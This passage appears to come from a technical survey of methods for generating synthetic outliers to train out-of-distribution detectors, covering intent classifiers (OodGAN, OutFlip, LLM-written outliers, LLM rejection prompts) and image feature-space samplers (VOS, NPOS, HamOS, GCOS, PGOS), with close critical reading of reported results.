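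The intent classifier trains first on the known requests and then stays fixed. The generator next learns to imitate those requests, as an ordinary language model would, and the discriminator learns to recognise the imitations. After that, the two train against each other.

Marek and colleagues tried adding the two rewards, the obvious way to make the generator score well with both networks. In some runs, the generator ended up repeating a single sentence that the intent classifier rewarded highly. Scaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 didn't prevent this.

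A made-up example shows how adding the two rewards allows this. Suppose that the generator's varied sentences score on average 0.5 from the discriminator and 0.4 from the classifier, a total of 0.9. One odd sentence scores 1.0 from the classifier. Even after the discriminator learns to recognize this sentence as generated and scores it only 0.05, its total is 1.05, so the generator maximizes its reward by writing only that sentence. The classifier's score for the sentence never falls, because the classifier is no longer being trained, and neither reward depends on variety.

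Marek and colleagues got the most stable results by alternating the rewards. For each batch, the generator takes one step using only the discriminator's reward and another using only the classifier's, and then the discriminator trains. In the first step, the odd sentence receives a reward of 0.05 while the others receive 0.5, so its share of the output falls. This can't fully explain the improvement, because two very small steps, one for each reward, add up to nearly the same change as one step on their sum. Perhaps the steps are large enough for the separation to matter. Marek and colleagues present the improvement as an empirical finding.

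Even so, an automatic filter had to remove some outliers that repeated one another or closely resembled a known request. The discriminator's reward encourages near-copies of known requests because it is higher for text that resembles a real request. If "show my reminders" is a known request, "show me my reminders" contaminates the outliers. Duplicates do less harm, but they don't cover any more of the unknown requests.

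### OodGAN on two datasets

Marek and colleagues generated as many outliers as there were known requests and trained a classifier with the entropy regularisation that Zheng and colleagues used. They tested it on OSQ, which has 150 intents, and ROSTD, which has twelve intents about alarms, reminders and the weather. ROSTD's unknown requests, such as "Where do pineapples grow", share no patterns with the known ones. All figures are percentages, and FPR95 treats OOD as the positive class.

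| Dataset | Outliers in training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | None | 97.6 | 8.1 | 99.1 |
| ROSTD | POG, rebuilt | 88.7 | 37.8 | 88.0 |
| ROSTD | OodGAN | 99.0 | 2.6 | 98.3 |
| OSQ | None | 90.9 | 28.1 | 89.0 |
| OSQ | POG, rebuilt | 88.8 | 36.5 | 88.0 |
| OSQ | OodGAN | 91.2 | 26.1 | 90.1 |

On ROSTD, a classifier trained without outliers wrongly rejects about 650 of the 8,000 known test requests when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Training with OodGAN's outliers reduces this to about 210. The improvement is only two points on OSQ, whose unknown requests resemble the known ones in style.

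Marek and colleagues report in their abstract a 28% relative improvement on OSQ, but this is over their own version of POG. They could not reproduce POG's published results, and their version does worse than a classifier trained without outliers. Compared with that classifier, OodGAN lowers FPR95 on OSQ by about 7%. Marek and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a difference of this size is reliable.

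The table leaves out the AUPR because its positive class seems to change from row to row, as it does in the results of Zheng and colleagues. OOD is supposed to be the positive class throughout, but the paper reports an AUPR on OSQ of 58.2% for POG and 98.0% without outliers, and 98.0% is too high for an AUROC of 90.9%. This also casts some doubt on the FPR95 figures.

### Replacing the word that carries the intent

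*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) starts from real requests and changes one word in each. It adapts HotFlip, an attack that swaps a word for a similar one to make a classifier give a wrong answer. OutFlip instead looks for a swap that changes what the user wants but not the classifier's answer.

Take "turn on the flashlight". OutFlip first measures how important each word $x_i$ is, by masking it and recording how far the logit $z_y$ of the correct intent drops:

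$$I_i = z_y(x) - z_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Suppose the logit is 6.0 for the whole request, 5.5 without "turn", 5.4 without "on", 5.9 without "the" and 1.5 without "flashlight". Removing "flashlight" lowers the logit the most, so it has the highest importance, 4.5, and is the word to replace. As a precaution, OutFlip replaces it only if it is among the five words that are most often the most important for this intent.

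Next it estimates how much the loss for the original intent would change if word $b$ took the place of word $a$:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

In this formula $x_i$ is a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the word that is present and 0 for the rest. One gradient computation therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement. A low value means that the classifier would probably still give the original answer. OutFlip keeps the 1% of words with the lowest values and drops those whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.3 to the original word. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

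| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | Similarity to "flashlight" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch | 0.01 | 0.85 | Dropped, same meaning |
| Bluetooth | 0.05 | 0.20 | Kept |
| alarm | 2.30 | 0.15 | Dropped, classifier would notice |

OutFlip picks one of the remaining words at random, here only "Bluetooth", and runs the classifier on the new sentence. If the classifier still predicts the flashlight intent, OutFlip adds "turn on the Bluetooth" to the training data for a reject class. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the procedure with the improved version. On ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, the number of new outliers fell from about 2,000 in the first round to 340 in the fourth, as the classifier mistook fewer altered sentences for known intents.

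Choi and colleagues tested OutFlip on ATIS, SNIPS (seven intents, such as playing music) and Kakao (48 intents, in Korean). The table shows F1 in percent, averaged over the known intents and the unknown class, for a small convolutional network. The margin-loss detector trains without outliers. It pulls requests with the same intent into a tight cluster and rejects requests that fall in sparse regions.

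| Dataset | Share of intents known | Softmax score, threshold 0.5 | Margin loss | OutFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 25% | 64.6 | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| ATIS | 75% | 62.0 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| SNIPS | 25% | 34.2 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS | 75% | 73.1 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| Kakao | 25% | 66.2 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Kakao | 75% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 86.9 |

The softmax column is a weak baseline because nobody tuned its threshold. OutFlip clearly beats the margin loss only on SNIPS with a quarter of the intents known, and it does worse than both softmax and the margin loss on Kakao with three quarters known. Choi and colleagues attribute the Kakao result to the Korean word embeddings, which scored 51% on a set of word analogies, compared with 83% for the English embeddings. When the embeddings are poor, the similarity check lets near-synonyms through, so the reject class ends up containing valid requests.

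OutFlip's outliers also work for classifiers other than the one they were made to fool. With a quarter of the SNIPS intents known, adding outliers made with the convolutional network to BERT's training data raised its F1 from 34.7% to 74.5%. A mixed feature vector can't be reused this way because it only has meaning inside the encoder that produced it.

Choi and colleagues read 200 of the outliers for ATIS and judged 186 to be correct, so contamination is around 7%. Twelve of the fourteen errors came from replacing the wrong word. For instance, "Denver" occurs in 797 of the 4,334 flight requests, so the classifier can treat it as a sign of the flight intent, but replacing it with another place still leaves a flight request.

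In another error, OutFlip changed "fare" to "airplane" in a question about the cheapest round trip, which turned a question about prices into a valid question about flights. The classifier still predicted "airfare", so OutFlip kept the sentence. The final check can't distinguish a request that no longer fits any known intent from one that now fits a different known intent but is misclassified.

Much cruder replacements also help. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) delete keywords from known requests or replace them with random strings, and use the results as outliers for a small sentence-encoder classifier. On average across six datasets of real user requests, this raised the share of unsupported requests the classifier caught from 38% to 49%, and its overall F1 from 60.0% to 65.8%. On one dataset, however, the share caught fell from 80% to 67%.

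### Outliers written by large language models

A large language model (LLM) can write fluent sentences without adversarial training or gradients. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to write outliers for two classifiers. One detects toxic comments on news sites, and the other detects harmful chatbot answers to questions about unethical behaviour.

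For near outliers, a single prompt gives examples of the known data and asks for new text on a different subject. One prompt shows five labelled news comments and asks for five film reviews, positive or negative to match the labels. For far outliers, the known data would make poor examples, so a first prompt asks for ten mathematics questions, and a second uses five of them as examples for writing more, with answers. A filter then removes malformed, repetitive, low-quality, very long and very short texts, but it does not check whether a text belongs to a known class.

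The detector is a smaller LLM with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned with a reject class. Abbas and colleagues compare it with what they call the ideal setting, in which the same model is fine-tuned on real outliers from the same source as the test data. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ID as the positive class.

| Known data | Unknown data | Best of four detectors without outliers | LLM-written outliers | Real outliers |
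|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Mathematics | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News comments | Python problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News comments | Film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| News comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Unethical behaviour | Mathematics | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unethical behaviour | Python problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unethical behaviour | Sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
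| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

LLM-written outliers work as well as real ones on far inputs, where the task is very easy for a model that has seen any mathematics or code. On near inputs, they work far better than no outliers but fall short of real ones, by more than 30 points on the drugs and weapons set. An 8-billion-parameter generator widened the gap slightly, to 13.6% on film reviews and 18.8% on the statements about minorities.

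These results depend on knowing the test data. The prompt for each test set names its subject, sometimes in detail. For drugs and weapons, Abbas and colleagues request questions about marijuana, laughing gas and rhinoceros horns. Their method needs no real outliers, but it requires knowing what the unknown inputs will be about, which a developer usually doesn't. They also tested the detector on a subject missing from its generated training data. After training on generated mathematics problems and statements about minorities, it still rejected Python problems perfectly. This is encouraging, but mathematics and code are both very different from news comments.

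Training on near outliers can also lower accuracy on the known classes. On the unethical-behaviour data, this accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.9% when the detector trained on generated questions about sex, drugs and weapons, and to 73.5% when it trained on real ones. Most of the loss therefore comes from the closeness of the subjects, not from faults in the generated text.

Part of the problem with the statements about minorities is how "out-of-distribution" is defined. The detector failed to reject 145 of them, but it correctly classified 111 of these as toxic or non-toxic. A toxic statement fits one of the two known classes whichever dataset it comes from, so it is debatable whether the detector should have rejected it.

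Abbas and colleagues worked on toxicity and harm, each with only two known classes, so how well the approach would work with 150 closely related intents can only be inferred. The gap on near inputs suggests that a prompt such as "write requests that this phone can't fulfil" would produce useful outliers, but less useful than real user requests.

### Cost, diversity and control over meaning

OodGAN has about two million parameters, compared with seven million for POG, so it takes little compute to run. Its main drawback is the adversarial training, which needs several stages and can collapse. OutFlip needs only a trained classifier and decent word embeddings. An LLM is much larger but works without any training, and the developer runs it only once, before deploying the detector.

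The three methods also vary in how much their outliers can differ from the known requests. OutFlip changes only one word of a sentence, so it can produce "turn on the Bluetooth" but not the question about pineapples. OodGAN can recombine patterns more freely, as in "Remind me of my 4pm and Game of Thrones alarm", but it learns all of them from the known requests. An LLM isn't limited to those patterns, and the variety of its outliers depends mostly on the prompt.

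The main attraction of an LLM is that a developer can tell it what to write about, whereas OodGAN and OutFlip rely only on a classifier, which measures uncertainty or agreement. But a prompt for an unsupported request doesn't always produce one. When Larson and colleagues collected OSQ, they gave people prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries, and only about 69% of the results were out of scope. Sorting them took expert knowledge of the 150 intents. An LLM has the same difficulty, and it can't account for a particular phone's lack of Bluetooth unless the prompt includes that fact.

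*Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, a 2024 study of intent encoders, reports a similar problem: ChatGPT was less reliable at negating requests directly, without a target intent. The researchers therefore wrote several negated intents by hand for each original intent and had ChatGPT rewrite each request to fit one of them, which left only the wording to ChatGPT.

Automatic checks could catch some of the remaining errors. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) has LLMs write extra examples of known intents and uses a sentence encoder to find ambiguous ones. The same comparison could flag outliers that lie too close to a known intent. But it would also flag "turn on the Bluetooth", which differs from "turn on the flashlight" only in the phone feature it names.

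### Asking a language model to reject requests

Results up to the end of 2025 don't show that training a detector is unnecessary, though an LLM that can write outliers can perhaps also recognise them when prompted. The prompt in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), for example, lists the intents, defines an out-of-scope label, and gives the preceding conversation, the output format and the utterance to classify.

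Arora and colleagues tried seven LLMs from the Claude and Mistral families. On average, these caught between 25% and 64% of unsupported requests, and the small classifier trained on crude outliers caught 49%, so the best LLMs were better at rejection. Detection got worse as the intents became broader or more numerous, and it declined faster for the LLMs than for the small classifier. The LLM they considered best overall took 1.7 seconds per request, compared with 0.03 seconds for the small classifier.

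Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), newer models typically accepted over 95% of requests within their assigned domain but were much less reliable at refusing requests outside it. Larger models generally did better, and the Qwen-3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 77.8 out of 100 overall in English.

Men, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reject or Not?*, tested LLMs on 11,913 utterances from the logs of a smart-home assistant. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5-Chat's responses that were correct with a generic prompt and with one the researchers had optimised.

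| Utterance | Correct response | Generic prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported command | Accept | 83.5 | 94.4 |
| Chat that the assistant can answer | Accept | 71.3 | 90.2 |
| Garbled or meaningless phrase | Reject | 86.8 | 46.7 |
| Unreasonable command | Reject | 54.4 | 36.7 |

The new prompt made the model more likely to accept any input, including commands such as setting an air conditioner to 40 °C. Changing the wording had the same effect as moving a threshold, but nobody could predict the size of the shift.

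Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because 95% of the utterances in the dataset should be accepted. A system that never rejected anything would score 95.0%, while GPT-5-Chat with the optimised prompt scored around 90%. The dataset doesn't settle the Bluetooth case either, because Men and colleagues label a clear command as acceptable even if their company's devices don't yet support it. LLMs have improved since these tests and may well reject more accurately now.

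Training for rejection can help an LLM too, and it requires no new sentences. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) take a known request and remove its intent from the list of options. If the only options for "Turn on the flashlight" are "set an alarm", "play music" and "send a message", the correct answer becomes "out of scope". A real user wrote the request, so it is fluent, and the example is mislabelled only if one of the remaining intents also fits.

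They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, using five requests per intent. On real requests to their company's booking system, the model caught 70% of unsupported requests, up from 40%, and its accuracy on supported ones rose from 77% to 86%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the requests it rejected were supported. On three public datasets, accuracy on supported requests fell by up to six points.

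To save time and money, Zaera and colleagues let a small classifier handle the easy requests and send only the uncertain ones to the LLM. With the fine-tuned model, overall F1 on the company's data was 85.2% when the fewest requests went to the LLM and 85.0% when all of them did. Without fine-tuning, F1 fell from 83.1% to 74.8% as more requests went to the LLM.

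## Sampling outliers in a classifier's feature space

A synthetic outlier can be just a feature vector, a set of activations for the classifier's final hidden layer. It goes straight into the last layer during training, so no GAN or decoder is needed. Zhan and colleagues made such outliers for dialogue by mixing the feature vectors of requests with different intents. The methods below, mostly for images, differ in how they find regions of the feature space with few known features.

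### One Gaussian per class

Most of this work builds on virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), introduced by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*. They developed it mainly for object detectors, networks that draw boxes around the objects in a picture and classify each one, but it works the same way for whole images. Training repeats five steps:

1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, 1,000 per class in the main test.
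2. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes.
3. Draw 10,000 vectors from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$ of each class.
4. Keep the vector with the lowest density and discard the other 9,999.
5. Compute the energy of each kept vector from the last layer's logits, and train the network to separate these energies from those of known objects.

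The density of a Gaussian falls with Mahalanobis distance from its mean, so step 4 keeps the vector farthest from its class mean by this measure. Step 5 uses the energy loss without margins, and the resulting probability of being in-distribution is also the detection score. The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

### A thin shell

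In a space with many dimensions, a region of low density is not very far from the data. Suppose each feature vector has 512 numbers, rescaled so that the class has a standard Gaussian distribution, with a variance of one in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary distance $r$ from the centre. Its square is a sum of 512 terms that average one each, so $r^2$ has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$.

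A typical sample thus lies about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ from the centre, give or take 0.7, and only one in 10,000 lies beyond about 25.3. The vector that VOS keeps is therefore roughly 12% farther out than an ordinary known feature. Density changes so steeply here that even a thin shell spans an enormous range of it, so the density at the kept vector is lower by a factor of about $e^{(640-512)/2} = e^{64}$, or $6 \times 10^{27}$.

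CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the Gaussian model were exactly right, the most unusual of them would lie about 25.2 from the class mean, which is about as far out as the outlier. The outlier would be about $\sqrt{512+640} \approx 33.9$ from a typical feature, only slightly more than the $\sqrt{512+512} = 32$ between two typical features. VOS draws its outliers from the model of the known data and selects them only for being rare.

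This geometry makes one ablation result puzzling. When Du and colleagues kept the ten least likely vectors per class instead of one, AUROC fell from 83.4% to 74.3%. Yet in 512 dimensions the tenth-farthest vector is about 24.8 from the centre, only 2% closer than the farthest. The larger number of outliers may matter more than their distance. Part of the drop may also be noise, since FPR95 did not change steadily with the number of outliers. It was 70% with four, 58% with five and 76% with ten.

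### What the fitted Gaussians add

Du and colleagues trained a detector on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and tested it on photographs from another set, COCO, that contain none of those 20 kinds. The table compares several sources of outliers.

| Outliers in training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None, energy score | 83.7 |
| Images from the joint GAN | 83.7 |
| Picture regions that probably show background | 77.3 |
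| Known features with Gaussian noise added | 68.0 |
| Gaussian noise alone | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2 |

VOS needs no extra data and comes within 1.5 points of using real outliers. Plain Gaussian noise gives almost half of VOS's improvement over the energy score. Fitting a Gaussian to each class adds another 2.7 points, and the standard deviation over three runs of VOS is 1.2. Adding noise to known features made the detector much worse, presumably because many of the resulting vectors still lay among the known ones.

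FPR95 (ID positive) fell from 56.9% with the energy score to 47.5% with VOS, and the object detector found known objects as well as before. On CIFAR-10 with one network, FPR95 fell from 33.0% with the energy score to 24.9% with VOS, but another method that uses no outliers reached 27.3%. With a second network, the best such method came within one percentage point of VOS.

### Noise around isolated features

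Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, drop the assumption that classes are Gaussian. Their method, NPOS, judges how isolated a feature is by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the known features, with $k$ in the hundreds:

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

NPOS picks the few hundred most isolated features of each class and makes many copies of each, adding Gaussian noise to every copy. From each group of copies, it keeps the one with the largest neighbour distance.

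Suppose the known features lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k = 2$. The feature at 10 is the most isolated, because its second-nearest neighbour is 8 away. If noise produces candidates at 8.5, 11 and 13, their second-nearest known features are 5.5, 8 and 10 away, so NPOS keeps the candidate at 13.

Tao and colleagues derive this from rejection sampling. In the exact version, a program picks a known feature at random, adds noise and accepts the result only if the estimated density of known data there is below a threshold. Most candidates would be rejected, so starting from isolated features saves time. Both versions still target the sparse edge of the known data, as VOS does. A feature may be isolated only because the picture is unusual. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to classifiers that learn new classes in stages, warns that these outliers can lie within the training data.

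In their main experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tune CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They change both the sampler and the classification loss, which pulls each image's features towards a fixed prototype vector for its class and so makes the classes more compact. Their ablations separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with ID as the positive class.

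| Classification loss | Gaussian sampler (VOS) | Nearest-neighbour sampler (NPOS) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| Prototype loss | 15.1 | 5.8 |

The new sampler helps a great deal when the classes are compact and hardly at all when they are not. The comparison in the first row is less direct because the original VOS also uses its own detection score. The outliers themselves clearly matter. With the prototype loss, delaying them until the last of 20 epochs, when they presumably had no effect, gave an FPR95 of 32.7%.

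The advantage shrinks on the full ImageNet, where both samplers reach an AUROC of 91.2% with the prototype loss. FPR95 is 37.9% for NPOS and 41.3% for the Gaussian sampler, but NPOS does worse on both sets of scene photographs. For a CIFAR-100 classifier trained from scratch, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 40.8%, compared with 68.2% for VOS. But on one set of scenes, NPOS had an FPR95 of 80.4%, compared with 30.0% for VOS and 73.4% for the softmax score without outliers.

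The best FPR95 for NPOS, 5.8%, also comes from a favourable run with favourable settings. Over five runs on the 100-class data, FPR95 averaged 7.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so 5.8% is about two standard deviations better than the average. FPR95 was 19.3% with 600 noisy candidates per feature, 5.8% with 1,000 and 10.6% with 1,400. The farthest of 1,000 random points in a high-dimensional space is hardly farther than the farthest of 600, so distance can't explain these differences. An engineer couldn't predict the right number of candidates without OOD data to test on.

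The noise may also be larger than one would expect for outliers meant to lie near a boundary. For training from scratch, Tao and colleagues set its variance to 0.1 per coordinate, which in 512 dimensions gives a noise vector about 7.2 long. NPOS scales features to length one before measuring neighbour distances but adds the noise to the unscaled vectors, so how close the outliers stay to the data depends on the length of those vectors. Tao and colleagues suggest that performance drops at very high variances because the outliers overlap with known data. But in so many dimensions, noise that large would usually move a vector far from all the data, so it seems more likely that performance drops because the outliers are too easy to distinguish from known data.

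### Moving between classes

In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) argue that the outliers produced by VOS and NPOS vary too little. Their method, HamOS, generates a chain of outliers, each starting from the previous one. The chain lies on the surface of a sphere because an extra branch of the network maps every feature vector to a vector of length one.

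For two neighbouring classes $u$ and $v$, HamOS measures how unfamiliar a point $z$ is by averaging its distances to the $k$-th nearest feature of each:

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert z - z_{u(k)}\rVert + \lVert z - z_{v(k)}\rVert\right)$$

The chain starts at the midpoint between the two class means, scaled back onto the sphere. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats $z$ as a ball on a surface of height $-\log P(z)$, which is lower in unfamiliar places. Each round gives the ball a random push and follows its path for several small steps. The total energy barely changes along the path, so the acceptance test accepts nearly every new position, even one far from the last. HamOS collects the positions from all the rounds as outliers without waiting for the chain to settle into its long-run distribution, because the aim is a range of easy and difficult outliers.

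A point inside a known class can have a high value of $P$. Suppose that one class is concentrated at 0° on a circle and another at 90°. The midpoint at 45° has an average distance of 0.77, and the point opposite it, at 225°, has 1.85. The point at −10° may well be an ordinary member of the first class, but it has an average distance of 0.85, more than the midpoint, because it is far from the second class.

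HamOS therefore adds a barrier. It estimates the density of every known class at the new position and rejects the move if the highest density exceeds that at the starting midpoint by more than a chosen margin. This also stops a chain from ending up in a third class. The protection depends on the density estimate and the margin, and it assumes that the midpoint is a safe reference.

Li and Zhang report that HamOS improves FPR95 by 27% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100 over competing methods, averaged over five test sets. The gain may be smaller on CIFAR-100 because its hundred classes leave less room between neighbouring classes, so a synthetic outlier is more likely to land inside one.

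### Small steps in unusual directions

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* describes a method, GCOS, that chooses the direction of an outlier first and its distance second. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the feature space and the variance of the known features along each. GCOS sets aside the directions that together account for about 90% of the variance and works with the rest, along which known features hardly differ. The outlier is

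$$z = \mu + \alpha v,$$

where $\mu$ is the class mean, $v$ one of these low-variance directions or their average, and $\alpha$ the length of the step.

The rule for $\alpha$ comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from the scores of held-out data. GCOS computes the Mahalanobis distances of a calibration set of known images and finds their 95th and 99th percentiles. It then draws $\alpha$ at random between the two step lengths that would place the outlier at these distances. The outlier should then be distinguishable from known data but not trivially easy to detect.

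In the 512-dimensional example, the two percentiles lie about 23.8 and 24.3 from the centre, so a GCOS outlier is slightly closer than a VOS outlier, but the main difference is in direction. A VOS outlier deviates by about 1.1 standard deviations in each of the 512 directions, much like a real feature. A GCOS outlier along a single component deviates by about 24 standard deviations in that direction and not at all in the others. No real feature would look like that if the Gaussian model held. The step can still be short in absolute terms because the standard deviation in that direction is small.

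The paper tests GCOS on unknown images from the same field as the known ones. The table gives AUROC in percent, with energy as the detection score.

| Known images | Unknown images | No outliers | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each in a fixed colour | The same digits with the colours exchanged | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Dog breeds | Similar breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Flawless industrial objects | Defective ones | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
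| Retinas, graded for diabetic damage | Retinas with other diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |

GCOS is the best of the three throughout, while training with VOS makes a classifier much worse at detecting defects than training without outliers does. GCOS also averages 93.5% over the four sets, compared with 92.0% for the better of two methods that generate outlier images with diffusion models, and it needs much less compute.

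Some of these margins rest on little data, though. For the defects, the paper reports an FPR95 of 27.69% without outliers and 23.08% with GCOS, which equal 18/65 and 15/65. If the negative class has 65 images, the improvement amounts to three images. Also, in two of the four tests, the "unknown" images belong to known classes. A user might prefer a classifier that accepts a seven in the wrong colour, since it is still a seven.

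In the paper's plots, GCOS outliers lie mostly on the outer sides of two neighbouring classes, while VOS also places some between them. The joint GAN probably left those outer sides uncovered. HamOS starts its chains halfway between two classes, but they can move outwards from there.

### A learned sampler for graphs

Sun, Yang and colleagues (*Learning to Explore*, 2026) criticise VOS, NPOS and HamOS for relying on fixed rules about distance or density. They instead use reinforcement learning to train an agent to find outliers. Their data are graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The graphs have no class labels, so an autoencoder first arranges them into a fixed number of clusters in a latent space.

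The agent starts halfway between two cluster centres and moves by one displacement vector at a time. Its reward depends on its distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster, the cluster's radius $r_i$ and a safety margin $\delta_i$:

$$R = -\sum_i \left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{r_i + \delta_i - d_i}{\delta_i}\right)\right]^2$$

For a cluster with a radius of 2 and a margin of 1, the PGOS agent loses 4 points at distance 1 from the centre, 1 point at distance 2, and none at distance 3 or more. An outer sphere around all the training data keeps the agent from moving too far away, and another term encourages varied movements near the edges of the clusters. A decoder turns the positions the agent visits into graphs, and the final detector trains on those graphs. PGOS is the only method in this section that gives the detector complete artificial inputs rather than vectors.

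PGOS had the best average rank (1.9) of sixteen methods on ten pairs of known and unknown datasets. For one pair, made up of networks of film actors, AUROC rose from 78.2% with the underlying detector to 85.4% with PGOS. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent but kept the rest of the system, AUROC was 76.8%, so the choice of positions matters.

The evidence that learning itself helps is weaker. The reward is a fixed rule about distance and doesn't depend on the detector's errors. Every position inside the outer sphere and beyond the safety margins earns a reward of zero. A program could instead draw random points from the sphere and discard those too close to a cluster. Only a comparison with that baseline would separate the benefit of a learned policy from the benefit of a sensible rule. The agent's outliers are also less useful when there are too few clusters.

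### Features that move during training

A feature vector has meaning only for the network weights that produced it, and every training step changes those weights. The vectors in a queue therefore come from slightly older versions of the network. Vectors for a rare class may be much older, because new examples seldom arrive to replace them. One objection to these methods is that they fit a boundary to outdated features.

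The usual remedy is to keep resampling and to introduce the outliers late, once the features have settled. VOS introduces them two thirds of the way through training. In a run of 18,000 iterations, its AUROC was 78.6% with outliers from iteration 2,000 and 83.4% with outliers from iteration 12,000. For NPOS, FPR95 was 9.4% with outliers from the first epoch, 5.8% from the tenth and 16.2% from the fifteenth. Starting too late leaves the network too little time to learn from the outliers.

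Old vectors seem to do less harm than too few vectors. When Du and colleagues enlarged the queue from 50 to 1,000 objects per class, the stored vectors must have been older on average, but AUROC rose from 77.0% to 83.4%. With 50 objects in each of 20 classes, the queue holds only 1,000 vectors, too few for a good estimate of the covariance matrix of a layer with about 1,000 dimensions.

GCOS recalibrates its percentiles every epoch, which keeps them up to date but loses conformal prediction's usual guarantee. That guarantee requires calibration data and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. In GCOS, the calibration data influence the training of the network that later scores them, so they are no longer exchangeable with new images. The percentiles are therefore only a reasonable way to choose a distance. *Geometrically Constrained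 Outlier Synthesis* acknowledges this and reserves a second calibration set for use after training.

Another limitation is that sampled vectors can do little to train the hidden layers. They enter the network after those layers, so their loss has no direct path back to the hidden weights. They adjust the last layer, while the hidden layers change mainly through the loss on known images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that real outlier images can improve a detector through its shared hidden layers, but vector outliers mostly don't provide that benefit. This may be why NPOS depends so heavily on a classification loss that makes the classes compact.

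### Vectors that no input produces

Some of the sampled vectors may be ones that the encoder cannot produce from any image. In many image classifiers, the last hidden layer averages the outputs of ReLU units, so its values are never negative, but a Gaussian can produce negative values. If each of 512 coordinates had only a 1% chance of being negative, independently of the others, 99.4% of the sampled vectors would contain at least one negative value. Real features also depend on one another in ways that a mean and a covariance matrix do not capture. Training on these samples could therefore teach the classifier to reject feature vectors that no image produces.

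An outlier sampled by VOS resembles the features of a rare but genuine known image if the Gaussian model fits well, but may correspond to no image if the model fits badly. By design, GCOS samples outliers outside the directions in which real images vary. NPOS does not model each class as a Gaussian, but it does add Gaussian noise. HamOS keeps its vectors at the correct length, but real features also satisfy other conditions.

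An outlier can still be useful even if no real input could produce its feature vector. The last layer is linear, so lowering its logits at one vector also changes them at others, including ones that real inputs can produce. The table of outlier sources supports this, since plain Gaussian noise improved AUROC by 2.3 points although hardly any of it can have matched a real object. An unreachable outlier is also safer than a contaminated one in one respect, because no known image has those exact features. But the benefit depends on how the boundary happens to extend from impossible vectors to possible ones, and the failure of VOS on industrial defects shows that the effect can be harmful.

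Nobody can diagnose such a failure by looking at the outliers. Du and colleagues say they can't show the outliers as pixels, and instead plot them in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring vectors together. The outliers lie around the edge of a class in the plot, but the plot can't show whether a vector corresponds to a real picture, or preserve the difference between distances of 22.6 and 25.3 in 512 dimensions.

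Decoding the vectors removes part of the problem, because every PGOS outlier is then a graph that a chemist could examine. However, the decoder proposes edges by comparing pairs of node vectors, and that step does not enforce the rules of chemistry, so a decoded molecule may be chemically impossible.

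## Generating outlier images with diffusion models

Outlier images, unlike the vectors that VOS and NPOS sample, can be inspected by eye and used to train every layer of the network. Since 2023, researchers have mostly made these images with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model.

A diffusion model learns by removing noise. During training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

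$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

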